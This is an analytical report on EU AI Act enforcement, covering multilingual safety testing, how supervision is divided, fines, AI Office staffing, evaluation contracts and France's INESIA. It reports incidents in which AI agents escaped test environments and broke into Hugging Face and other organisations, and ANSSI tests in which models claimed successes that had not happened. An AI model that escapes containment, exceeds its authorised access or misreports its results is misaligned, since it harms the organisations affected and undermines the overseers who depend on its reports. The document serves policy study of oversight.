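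The sample of 200 is enough to spot a bad automated grader but not to measure its error rate precisely. If the grader were wrong on 8% of the sample in one language, its true error rate would probably be between 4% and 12%. For a single risk, with 50 checked answers, the range would be about twice as wide. The five repeats don't narrow these ranges much, since they use the same prompts.

A purely random sample would also waste much of the graders' time. If a model gave harmful answers to 2% of prompts, only about four of the 200 responses would be harmful. Graders would do better to read every answer that the automated grader flags as harmful or borderline, plus a smaller random sample of the rest to find harmful answers it missed.

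### Does anyone require tests beyond English?

The third draft of the Code of Practice asked providers of multilingual models to test safety in all major European languages, according to *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a set of industry comments in the German parliament's lobby register. The comments objected that developers lack the tools to do this at scale, and asked to limit the tests to languages the provider claims to support.

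The final Code's rules on model evaluation (Samwald et al.) do not name any languages, but they require evaluations to match the model's expected use and to have "external validity", meaning that the results hold outside the test. A provider that advertises 24 languages would struggle to meet that standard with tests in English alone.

For public models, the wording that industry wanted would be stricter than a rule about "major" languages. EUROPA has promised all 24 official languages, so it would have to test all 24 under industry's wording, while the "major" languages rule might leave out Maltese and Irish.

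The AI Office does not appear to have set a language requirement of its own. In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues proposed requiring providers of systemic-risk models to report what their models can do in all 24 official EU languages and how well their safeguards hold in any language. They note that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of language. The Charter binds EU institutions, so this is a better argument for the AI Office to request such tests than for private developers to run them voluntarily.

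The Office already has one way to get providers to consider multilingual results. Under the Code, when providers identify risks, they must take account of information from the network of AI safety institutes if the Office has endorsed it for that purpose. This duty does not apply to the current public models, which are below the systemic-risk threshold.

### Could the public consortia supply the tests?

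OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM and Tilde have spent years collecting text and building benchmarks in languages that the large American companies care much less about. They are obvious groups to ask for a Latvian or Slovenian safety test, and the Code encourages providers to share evaluation methods. RefusEU shows that public research bodies can do this work, since two of its three developers are at NASK, a Polish national research institute.

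However, a consortium that writes the test for its own model knows the questions in advance. It could train on them, even by accident, or favour topics that the model handles well. RefusEU is available online, so any developer could train on it too. Kanepajs and colleagues kept their translated prompts private partly for this reason.

Consortia could test each other's models instead, but they compete for the same grants and computing time. A team might be harsh on a rival, or lenient in the hope of similar treatment later. A small language may not have a second team. Many of the people best qualified to write a Latvian test, for example, probably work at Tilde or have worked with it.

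It would be better for the consortia to write prompts and an independent body to run the test. That body could collect far more prompts than it needed, add its own, keep its final selection secret and hire graders with no connection to the model. The consortia would contribute their knowledge of the languages without knowing the exact questions or grading the answers.

The Commission's translation department, rather than the consortia, could supply the translators, except for tests of the model that the department built itself. Producing EU legislation and other major documents in all 24 languages costs about €1 billion a year, according to Kanepajs and colleagues, so two years of one person's time would add very little to that.

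## How supervision is divided between the AI Office and national authorities

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most of the AI systems that others build on those models. In July 2026, lawmakers gave the AI Office supervision of some systems as well, so a system's supervisor now depends on who made the model, who made the system and where people use it.

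### ALIA and a ministry's chatbot

Suppose a Spanish ministry used ALIA to build a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about public services. The AI Office would supervise ALIA, whose provider would most likely be BSC. The ministry would be the provider of the chatbot, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, would normally supervise the chatbot.

AESIA has no power under the Act over ALIA itself, so BSC's statement that the agency verifies the ALIA models must refer to a voluntary arrangement or a provision of Spanish law.

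Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, so AESIA could already act against the ministry if its chatbot did not. The AI Office would have to wait longer to act against BSC, because ALIA-40B came out early enough that BSC has until August 2027 to comply. If the ministry also used the chatbot to help decide who receives benefits, the chatbot would probably count as a high-risk system, and much stricter rules would apply from December 2027.

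If AESIA found that the chatbot broke the rules and endangered people's health, safety or rights, it could order the ministry to correct or withdraw the chatbot within 15 working days. If the fault came from ALIA, the ministry might not be able to fix it, and AESIA could not order BSC to retrain the model. The ministry could add a filter or switch to another model.

The ministry could complain to the European Commission about BSC, because the Commission accepts complaints from organisations that build on someone else's model (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). However, the ministry would have to allege that BSC had broken Articles 53 to 55, and those articles do not require a model without systemic risk to give safe answers. If ALIA qualifies for the open-source exemption, the ministry also could not complain that BSC had failed to write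 documentation for it. The ministry would have to rely on its contract with BSC, if it had one, or on BSC's goodwill.

### The AI Office's powers over models

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can take increasingly strong steps against a model's provider.

The AI Office can start by requesting information under Article 91, such as technical documentation or details of the training data. With ALIA, it might ask how many tokens BSC used, since outsiders can only estimate the training compute. Providers must answer a formal request. If a provider does not, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

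Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. Anyone can download ALIA, so the Office would need BSC's help mainly to get code or intermediate versions that BSC had not released.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office can first hold a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. For instance, if a future ALIA model had systemic risk, BSC could offer to keep the weights private until it had repeated a test that gave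 worrying results.

On 11 September 2026, after a series of incidents with OpenAI's AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised this power in connection with specific incidents.

### What a turnover-based fine means for a university

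Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the limit is never below €15 million, it is proportionally heavier for small organisations. According to Christoph, Google's parent company, Alphabet, could have to pay more than €9 billion, or 3% of its turnover. A research centre with an annual budget of €200 million could have to pay €15 million, or 7.5% of its budget.

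For a large university, the maximum fine depends on what counts as turnover. A university might have an annual income of €1.5 billion, with €200 million from fees, contracts and licences and the rest from public funding. The maximum would be €45 million if the Commission counted all of that income, but €15 million if it counted only the €200 million.

Turnover usually means sales, which favours the lower figure. When lawmakers gave the AI Office power in 2026 to impose daily penalties over AI systems, they based those penalties on "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", wording that fits a grant-funded organisation much better.

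These are maximums, and the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. Fining a public research centre would mostly move money from one public budget to another. If BSC published a poor training summary, an order to correct it would help authors and publishers more than a fine would.

AESIA may have less power to fine the ministry than the Commission has to fine BSC. The Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so Spain could exempt its own ministries. Member states have no such choice over the Commission's fines on model providers.

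### The systems that moved to the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that delayed the rules for high-risk systems, also changed who supervises some AI systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

The AI Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system if the system's provider, or another company in the provider's group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, which EU law defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text.

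Even where one provider made both the model and the system, national authorities supervise some systems instead of the AI Office, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. These exceptions cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, along with certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

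The table applies the rules to ALIA, on the assumption that BSC is its provider. All the systems in it are hypothetical.

| Model or system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| ALIA itself | AI Office |
| Chatbot that a ministry builds on ALIA | AESIA |
| Chatbot that BSC builds on ALIA | AI Office |
| A ministry's use of BSC's chatbot | AESIA |
| ALIA-based assistant inside a very large search engine | AI Office |
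| BSC system that helps judges interpret the law | A Spanish authority, not necessarily AESIA |
| ALIA-based chatbot used by an EU agency | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The supervisor can therefore depend on whose name the chatbot is launched under. If the ministry paid BSC to build the chatbot but launched it under the ministry's name, the ministry would probably be its provider and AESIA would supervise it. If BSC launched the same chatbot under its own name, the AI Office would supervise BSC, while AESIA would still supervise the ministry's use of it.

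It is uncertain who ALIA's legal provider is. If it is a ministry, and that ministry also built the chatbot, the AI Office would supervise the chatbot instead of AESIA. BSC and a ministry might also count as parts of the same "undertaking", since the Spanish government is the largest member of the consortium that runs BSC. This seems unlikely, because an undertaking is normally a single economic unit, and a research centre that makes its own decisions does not form one with a ministry.

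The change makes sense for a company such as Google, whose chatbot and model are hard to examine separately. It does little for public language models, which governments fund largely so that others can build on them. National authorities will supervise most of the resulting products but will have no power over the underlying models.

#### Stronger powers over systems than over models

The AI Office also received powers over the systems it took over that Christoph does not list among its powers over models. It can inspect a provider's premises, with a judge's approval where national law requires it, and order the provider to keep documents. It can also recover the cost of an investigation from a provider that broke the rules. The Office could apparently inspect BSC's premises to investigate a chatbot but not to investigate ALIA itself.

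It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a provider's average daily income, for example to make the provider answer a binding request for information. For a research centre with an annual income of €200 million, the maximum would be about €27,000 a day.

The Office generally has five years to impose a fine over a system. Draft procedural rules would let each of six kinds of investigative step restart the five years, up to a limit of ten (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A university would need to keep its records for about that long, even if the team that built the system had left.

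In these cases, AESIA would still have to assist the AI Office if the Office needed access to a Spanish public body's data or AI system. The Office must also notify AESIA before it bans or withdraws a system from the Spanish market.

### AI systems used by EU institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also enforces the AI Act for the AI systems those institutions use. If an EU agency used an ALIA-based chatbot to answer questions from the public, the EDPS would supervise the chatbot and the AI Office would supervise ALIA.

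The division is less clear for the document-summary service that the Commission runs on its own translation department's model. If that model counts as a new general-purpose model, the Commission made both the model and the system, which would normally put the AI Office in charge. The amended article does not list EU institutions among its exceptions, but a separate article makes the EDPS the supervisor of their systems, and the Commission describes the division the same way. That is the better reading, since the AI Office is part of the Commission and would otherwise supervise its own institution's service.

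### How a national authority can get help

If AESIA investigated the ministry's chatbot, it might need information only BSC had, such as what ALIA's training data contained. If the chatbot were a high-risk system, AESIA could require the ministry to hand over the chatbot's documentation and the data used to develop it, but the ministry might know very little about ALIA's training.

AESIA would first have to make all appropriate efforts to get the information itself. It could then send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant and can use its own powers to get that information from BSC. This procedure covers only high-risk systems. If the chatbot only told people when an office was open, AESIA would have to ask for help informally.

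If AESIA suspected that a chatbot made by BSC broke the rules, it could ask the AI Office, which supervises such a system, to investigate. AESIA would give the facts and the rules it thought BSC had broken. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time if the chatbot is giving people harmful advice.

The request has to go through a country's single point of contact for the AI Act. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who theirs was, although the deadline was August 2025 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A country without a contact point could find it hard to use the procedure.

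The AI Office can in turn ask AESIA to carry out an inspection in Spain on its behalf, or appoint AESIA's experts to an investigation if the agency agrees. This could be useful when investigating a Spanish-language chatbot, since AESIA's staff would understand both the chatbot's answers and the public services it described.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office used its new powers over model providers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Forkast, a news site, gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better, because Euractiv reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. Forkast's date may come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, who confirmed the requests on 29 August, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

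Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave external evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions on Article 55.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

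No public developer is known to have received a request. The Commission has not published the full list of recipients, so it may have contacted one about copyright. EuroLLM and Tilde had models on the market that were already subject to the copyright duties. BSC and the Apertus team are less likely recipients, because BSC's ALIA-40B has until 2027 to comply and the Apertus team had published its training summary. Public developers probably did not receive the questions on Article 55, since none of their models is known to have systemic risk.

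### Incidents before release

In October, Virkkunen said that the Office had later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about specific incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the Office found them insufficient.

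In November, the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three campaign groups urged EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement powers and to build the capacity to check what providers say about their compute and test results.

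It is unclear how far the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. Huxiu argues that unreleased models fall outside the rules because the Act exempts work before release. But Article 55 covers risks from developing a model with systemic risk, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind, not escapes.

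OpenAI and Anthropic already have models on the EU market, so the AI Office can at least ask how they manage those models' risks. It would have a weaker case against a developer that had never released a model. For example, the EFAI laboratory could train a very capable model purely for research. If that model broke into another organisation's network, the Office might have no power to investigate, leaving the case to the police and national cybersecurity agencies.

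### No authority has to test a model before release

The AI Office can evaluate a model, but the Act does not require it to, before or after release. National authorities do not have to test models either. BSC could publish the next ALIA model without waiting for the AI Office or AESIA to examine it. BSC itself would not have to test the model for large-scale harm unless it had systemic risk.

The Omnibus introduced official testing before release for a few AI systems. The AI Office is responsible for this testing when a high-risk system under its supervision needs an independent assessment. Approved public or private bodies will carry out the tests, and the provider will pay them. This will mainly affect some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, so it would not cover an ordinary chatbot built on ALIA.

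Most other high-risk systems will need only an assessment by their own provider. If the ministry's chatbot helped decide who received benefits, the ministry would therefore assess it before launch, and AESIA could step in later. A public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, could also ask AESIA to organise a test of the chatbot if the documents did not show whether it discriminated. AESIA would have to do so within a reasonable time, but the chatbot might already have affected people's benefits by then.

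## The AI Office's technical staff, advisers and contractors

The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, but its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, who also have many other duties. A panel of scientists, two other EU bodies and contractors who share about €9 million help them. By a rough estimate, a public model that crossed the systemic-risk threshold today could wait almost two years for a full evaluation.

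### How many people could test a model

The best official figures come from Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, who said in spring 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. Virkkunen was replying to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. After revelations about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, he had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

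Later press figures for the unit differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 in July, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 from late September. The lower figure may exclude administrative staff or vacant posts.

A separate unit handles regulation and compliance. Together, the two units had 71 people in late July, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. About half of the Office's staff therefore work on other things, such as robotics and AI innovation. The European Commission lists technology specialists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants among them.

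The Commission does not appear to have published how many people run evaluations. A 2026 article in *Science* on keeping risk evaluations proportionate has nine authors from the AI Office and two from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), according to the Commission. This suggests a team of perhaps ten people with expertise in the subject, although writing about evaluations is different from running them.

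| Who is counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | Over 140 | Spring 2026 |
| Safety unit and regulation unit together | 71 | Late July 2026 |
| Safety unit | Over 40 (Virkkunen); 36 (Stan); about 40 (Uuk) | Spring, July and September 2026 |
| Technical staff in the safety unit | More than half of the unit | Spring 2026 |
| People who run evaluations | Unpublished | |

The technical staff cannot spend all their time on tests, because they also have to read providers' model reports, draft requests for information, follow up on incidents and check the contractors' work.

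### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious problem. The Office's job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a Transformer article from around September 2025. EU staff pay little tax, so this is a good salary by academic standards, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave the Office little room to offer more. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can pay above normal civil-service rates.

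The Office also recruits from a smaller pool than the British institute, which can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. The Office's staff must be EU citizens, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that there is probably an unwritten political wish to balance nationalities. In August 2025 the British institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.

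The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, which needs lawyers as well as scientists because it has to enforce a law. It also benefits from a mix of nationalities, since it may have to judge a model's answers in Latvian or Maltese. Still, at least two of its staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

Applications take several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Senior posts have taken much longer to fill. The safety unit had no head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant a year later.

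The Commission expects about 40 more posts across the safety and regulation units during 2027, according to Politis. That would be an increase of more than half. These are contract posts, and Commission departments can usually keep contract staff for no more than six years. An evaluator who joins in 2027 may therefore have to leave just as the first models trained at the gigafactories become common.

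### The scientists and agencies that help

The Scientific Panel has 60 independent AI experts and held its first meeting in summer 2026, according to the European Commission. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a specific risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Office does not have to act on an alert.

The panel cannot itself demand documents from a provider and has to ask the Commission to do so. This limit matters less for fully open models such as Apertus, which members can test themselves. A warning about a public model could therefore come from a panel member's own experiments, without taking up the time of the Office's evaluators.

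The Office can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation, as Christoph explains. Sixty experts would more than double the size of the safety unit if they worked full time, but most presumably have jobs elsewhere. Members who work at a university in EuroLLM or OpenEuroLLM would have to stay out of any evaluation of that consortium's models.

Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, is now the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. The job covers innovation and the adoption of AI as well as model testing and evaluation. The JRC contributes research, including the study of training compute by Erben and colleagues.

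ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has more direct experience of the leading models. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in spring 2026. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reports in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* that the agency got access late but was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. The EU wanted above all to improve its own security. The AI Office could learn a lot about cyberattacks from ENISA's results, but much less about biological weapons or manipulation.

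### The evaluation contracts

In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the tender's value as €9,080,000. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme. The same programme supports OpenEuroLLM.

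The Commission divided the work into six contracts, called lots. Five of them each cover one type of risk: the four specified in the Code of Practice, and "sociotechnical" risks such as the erosion of democratic processes. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets similar tasks for all five.

The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause the harm and what level of ability would be worrying. It then builds new tests that only the Commission can see. It also adapts existing public tests, writes a standard procedure and reporting template, and briefs the Office regularly on new models and incidents. The contractor carries out more complex evaluations, such as adversarial testing and uplift studies, when the Office asks.

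The sixth lot is for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which the Office can use for several kinds of risk.

#### Who holds them

A consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026), the consortium's main partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, and the work will take three years. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar tests from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026).

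The Commission awarded contracts on loss of control in late 2025. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) names the evaluation organisation METR and the research group Epoch AI among the contractors. It also mentions EquiStamp, an American company that tests models for weaknesses.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, has the contract for the sociotechnical lot until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

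The cyber lot came last. On 5 November 2026, Capgemini (2026) announced that it would lead a consortium with Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's measurement laboratory. It gave no end date. The announcement came more than 14 months after the deadline for bids, and after a summer in which AI agents had been behind several break-ins. Part of the delay may have been between the award and the announcement.

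The values of the first four lots in the table come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post encouraging AI safety groups to bid for public money. Subtracting these from the total leaves €2.28 million for the last two combined.

| Lot | Value | Known contractors | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI | Three years from early 2026 |
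| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, LNE | Announced November 2026; length unclear |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR, Epoch AI and probably EquiStamp | Awarded late 2025; length unclear |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead unclear | Unclear |
| 5. Sociotechnical | €2.28 million together with lot 6 | Technopolis Group (lead), TNO and others | January 2026 to end of 2028 |
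| 6. Software for testing agents | See lot 5 | Unclear | Unclear |

#### What €9 million buys

If every lot lasts three years, the Commission is spending about €3 million a year. At €150,000 a year for a specialist, including overheads, that pays for about 20 people across all six lots. The manipulation lot would pay for fewer than three. One good study of whether a model can change people's political opinions, with consenting participants and a control group, could take them much of a year.

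The contracts give the Office access to people it could not hire, including Americans. METR is based in Berkeley, so the EU is relying partly on American expertise to supervise mostly American companies. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. It accepts no money from AI companies but accepts a large amount of free use of their models.

*Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) suggests that the cyber programme could lead to compulsory technical audits before powerful models go on sale in the EU. That would require a change in the law. The contracts will at least give the Office its own tests to run when it chooses.

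### The July 2026 incident and the critics

The AI Office was days away from gaining its enforcement powers when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", according to Gao. More evaluators would not have changed this, because the Office relies on companies to inform it promptly and does not monitor their laboratories itself.

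Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, blames the Commission more broadly. After the summer's incidents, he said that its working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing field and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In December 2024 he had argued that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 staff, nearly three times as many as they have now.

The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended a somewhat lower target of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Christoph reports. Eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AI Founders expects the Office's small team to act mostly on complaints rather than make regular checks. If so, the Office is more likely to contact a public developer about a publisher's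 copyright complaint than about an evaluator's test of its model.

Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the rules taking effect, but it had more staff than the AI Office and could draw on years of experience in competition cases.

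The Commission replies that the Office has technical staff, gets help from ENISA and can now compel companies to cooperate. It used its new powers within weeks to send formal requests for information. The OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) reports that Virkkunen and other EU officials warned in August that some models had escaped their test environments, and that they stressed the need for continuous human oversight. In the autumn, Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for national AI safety organisations to work together more closely.

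This fairly answers the charge that the Commission is doing nothing, but it is weaker evidence that the Office has the capacity to evaluate models. A few lawyers and engineers can send a letter to 30 companies, but testing even one company's model thoroughly takes much longer. The Office does not appear to have announced any full evaluation under its new powers.

### How many models the Office could evaluate

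The estimate below rests on assumptions, because the Commission publishes neither the number of evaluators nor the time an evaluation takes.

If 24 of the safety unit's 40 people are technical and spend half their time on evaluations, the unit has the equivalent of 12 full-time evaluators. At 44 working weeks each, that gives 528 person-weeks a year.

Suppose also that the Office needs the same two specialists per risk as a university-led consortium would, or 32 person-weeks in all. Setting up the model, getting the best performance out of it and writing the report might add another 16, for a total of 48:

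12 evaluators × 44 weeks ÷ 48 person-weeks = 11 evaluations a year

The number of models is also a guess. If ten companies each released two systemic-risk models a year, the Office would have 20 to evaluate and its backlog would grow by nine every year.

If a public model, such as a larger Apertus, arrived when the 20 others were already waiting, and the Office took them in order of arrival, it would finish evaluating the public model after about 23 months. The developers would probably have replaced the model by then, since Apertus 1.5 came out less than 11 months after the first version. If the Office took the most dangerous models first, as it should, it might never get to a public model well behind the leading ones.

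More staff would change this considerably. The next table assumes that evaluators keep their current share of the safety and regulation units, and that 21 models, including the public one, need evaluating each year.

| Staff in the two units | Evaluations a year | Change in the backlog each year |
|---|---|---|
| 71 (today) | 11 | Grows by 10 |
| 111 (with the posts expected in 2027) | 17 | Grows by 4 |
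| 160 (Pour Demain's target) | 25 | Shrinks by 4 |
| 200 (Voss's target) | 31 | Shrinks by 10 |

On these assumptions, the posts planned for 2027 would be too few, but Pour Demain's target would be enough. If Pour Demain meant 160 people in the safety unit alone, the Office could do far more than 25 evaluations.

The contractors could help in the meantime. If they spent a quarter of their time on evaluations, they would add the equivalent of five people and between four and five evaluations a year, but the Office would still fall behind.

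The 48 person-weeks figure is the least certain assumption, especially for the leading models, which constantly need new tests. British engineers spent five months building a particularly hard hacking test, according to *« Le monde du cyber a fondamentalement changé »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed it in a little over five hours, for about $50, using a flaw none of the engineers had noticed. Tests that the Office's contractors finish in 2027 could be too easy for the best models well before the contracts end.

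Those tests could still work well on a weaker public model. The Office also would not have to evaluate every model in full, because it can start with the provider's own report and test only where the report leaves doubts.

A short check of a public model might take two people three weeks, using existing tests on weights they can download. That is six person-weeks, about 1% of the evaluators' year. The Office could do this without delaying its work on OpenAI or Anthropic, and it would learn whether the public model needed a full evaluation.

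## INESIA and other national testing bodies

The AI Office can compel a developer to hand over a model but has few people to test it. France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, can draw on experienced testers, but the AI Act gives it no power over general-purpose models. Spain, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have focused more on choosing supervisors for AI systems than on building laboratories that could test whether a model could cause large-scale harm.

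### How INESIA works

The French government launched INESIA in January 2025 as a partnership between existing public bodies. It did not create a new legal entity, so one of the members has to hire staff or sign contracts on INESIA's behalf. INESIA's researchers and engineers come from the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and the digital-platform unit PEReN, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*. INESIA does not appear to have published a headcount or a budget of its own.

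Two parts of the French government with different priorities steer INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) is concerned with threats to the state, while the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) promotes French industry. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, recorded in Opecst's *Où va l'IA* (2026), a DGE official said the directorate's work included supporting AI innovation, helping companies adopt AI and implementing the AI Act.

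LNE gives INESIA three missions: evaluating how reliable and capable models are, making advanced models secure, and supporting regulation.

### How much testing its members could do

LNE has the longest record of testing. By early 2025 it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in language processing, image processing and robotics over more than 15 years. Its AI evaluation department had about fifteen engineers and PhDs in 2025.

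That is roughly 100 evaluations a year. Even if the department had always been its present size, each would have taken fewer than seven person-weeks (15 people × 44 weeks ÷ 100). A full evaluation for systemic risk might take 48 person-weeks, on the assumptions used earlier for the AI Office. LNE's past evaluations are therefore closer in scale to the short check a weak public model would need. If all fifteen people did nothing but full evaluations, they could complete nearly 14 a year, slightly more than the estimate for the AI Office. But they would need biologists and psychologists from elsewhere, and LNE has other work to do.

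Inria is launching a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The programme is funded through France 2030, the state's investment plan. INESIA contributes to it, but the budget is not INESIA's. At €150,000 per specialist per year, the money would pay for 90 person-years of work. The budget is about one and a half times the combined value of all the AI Office's evaluation contracts, but a research programme mostly produces new methods and trained people, and it may not have a team available when a model needs urgent testing.

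Funding for Inria's programme is small next to France's spending on AI itself. The state invested €1.1 billion in the 2023–2025 phase of its national AI strategy, according to a report published by Vie publique. The programme's funding equals a little over 1% of that.

### What INESIA has published

On 7 December 2026, INESIA presented its work at a scientific conference. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) calls this the institute's first published work, although French testers had already written a chapter of the AI safety institutes' joint report on multilingual testing. ANSSI lists four areas of work, which the table compares with the four risks specified in the Code of Practice.

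| INESIA's area | What it measures, according to ANSSI | Closest risk in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Whether models can contribute to an attack on a computer system | Cyber offence |
| AI agents | Described in the same words as cybersecurity | Cyber offence, perhaps loss of control |
| Nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical and explosive risks | Sensitive knowledge that models share about biology and chemistry | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm |
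| Information manipulation | How models position themselves on narratives in public debate | Harmful manipulation |

INESIA covers more of these risks than the public developers' own tests do, but some of its measurements are narrow. A model can recite sensitive facts about a pathogen without being able to guide a beginner through the laboratory work, and ANSSI does not mention an uplift study, which would test for that ability. Likewise, a model may repeat a foreign government's story without persuading anyone. The description of INESIA's work on agents is probably a copying error, so it is hard to know whether INESIA has studied agents that resist human control.

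The most substantial publication is a technical report on cybersecurity by ANSSI, Inria and PEReN. The testers had AI models take control of the fans in a replica road tunnel and work on flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, reports that the models impressed the testers as often as they stumbled, and still claimed successes that had not happened. Testers who believe a model's own account will therefore overestimate the model, but with a replica tunnel they can check whether the fans actually changed speed.

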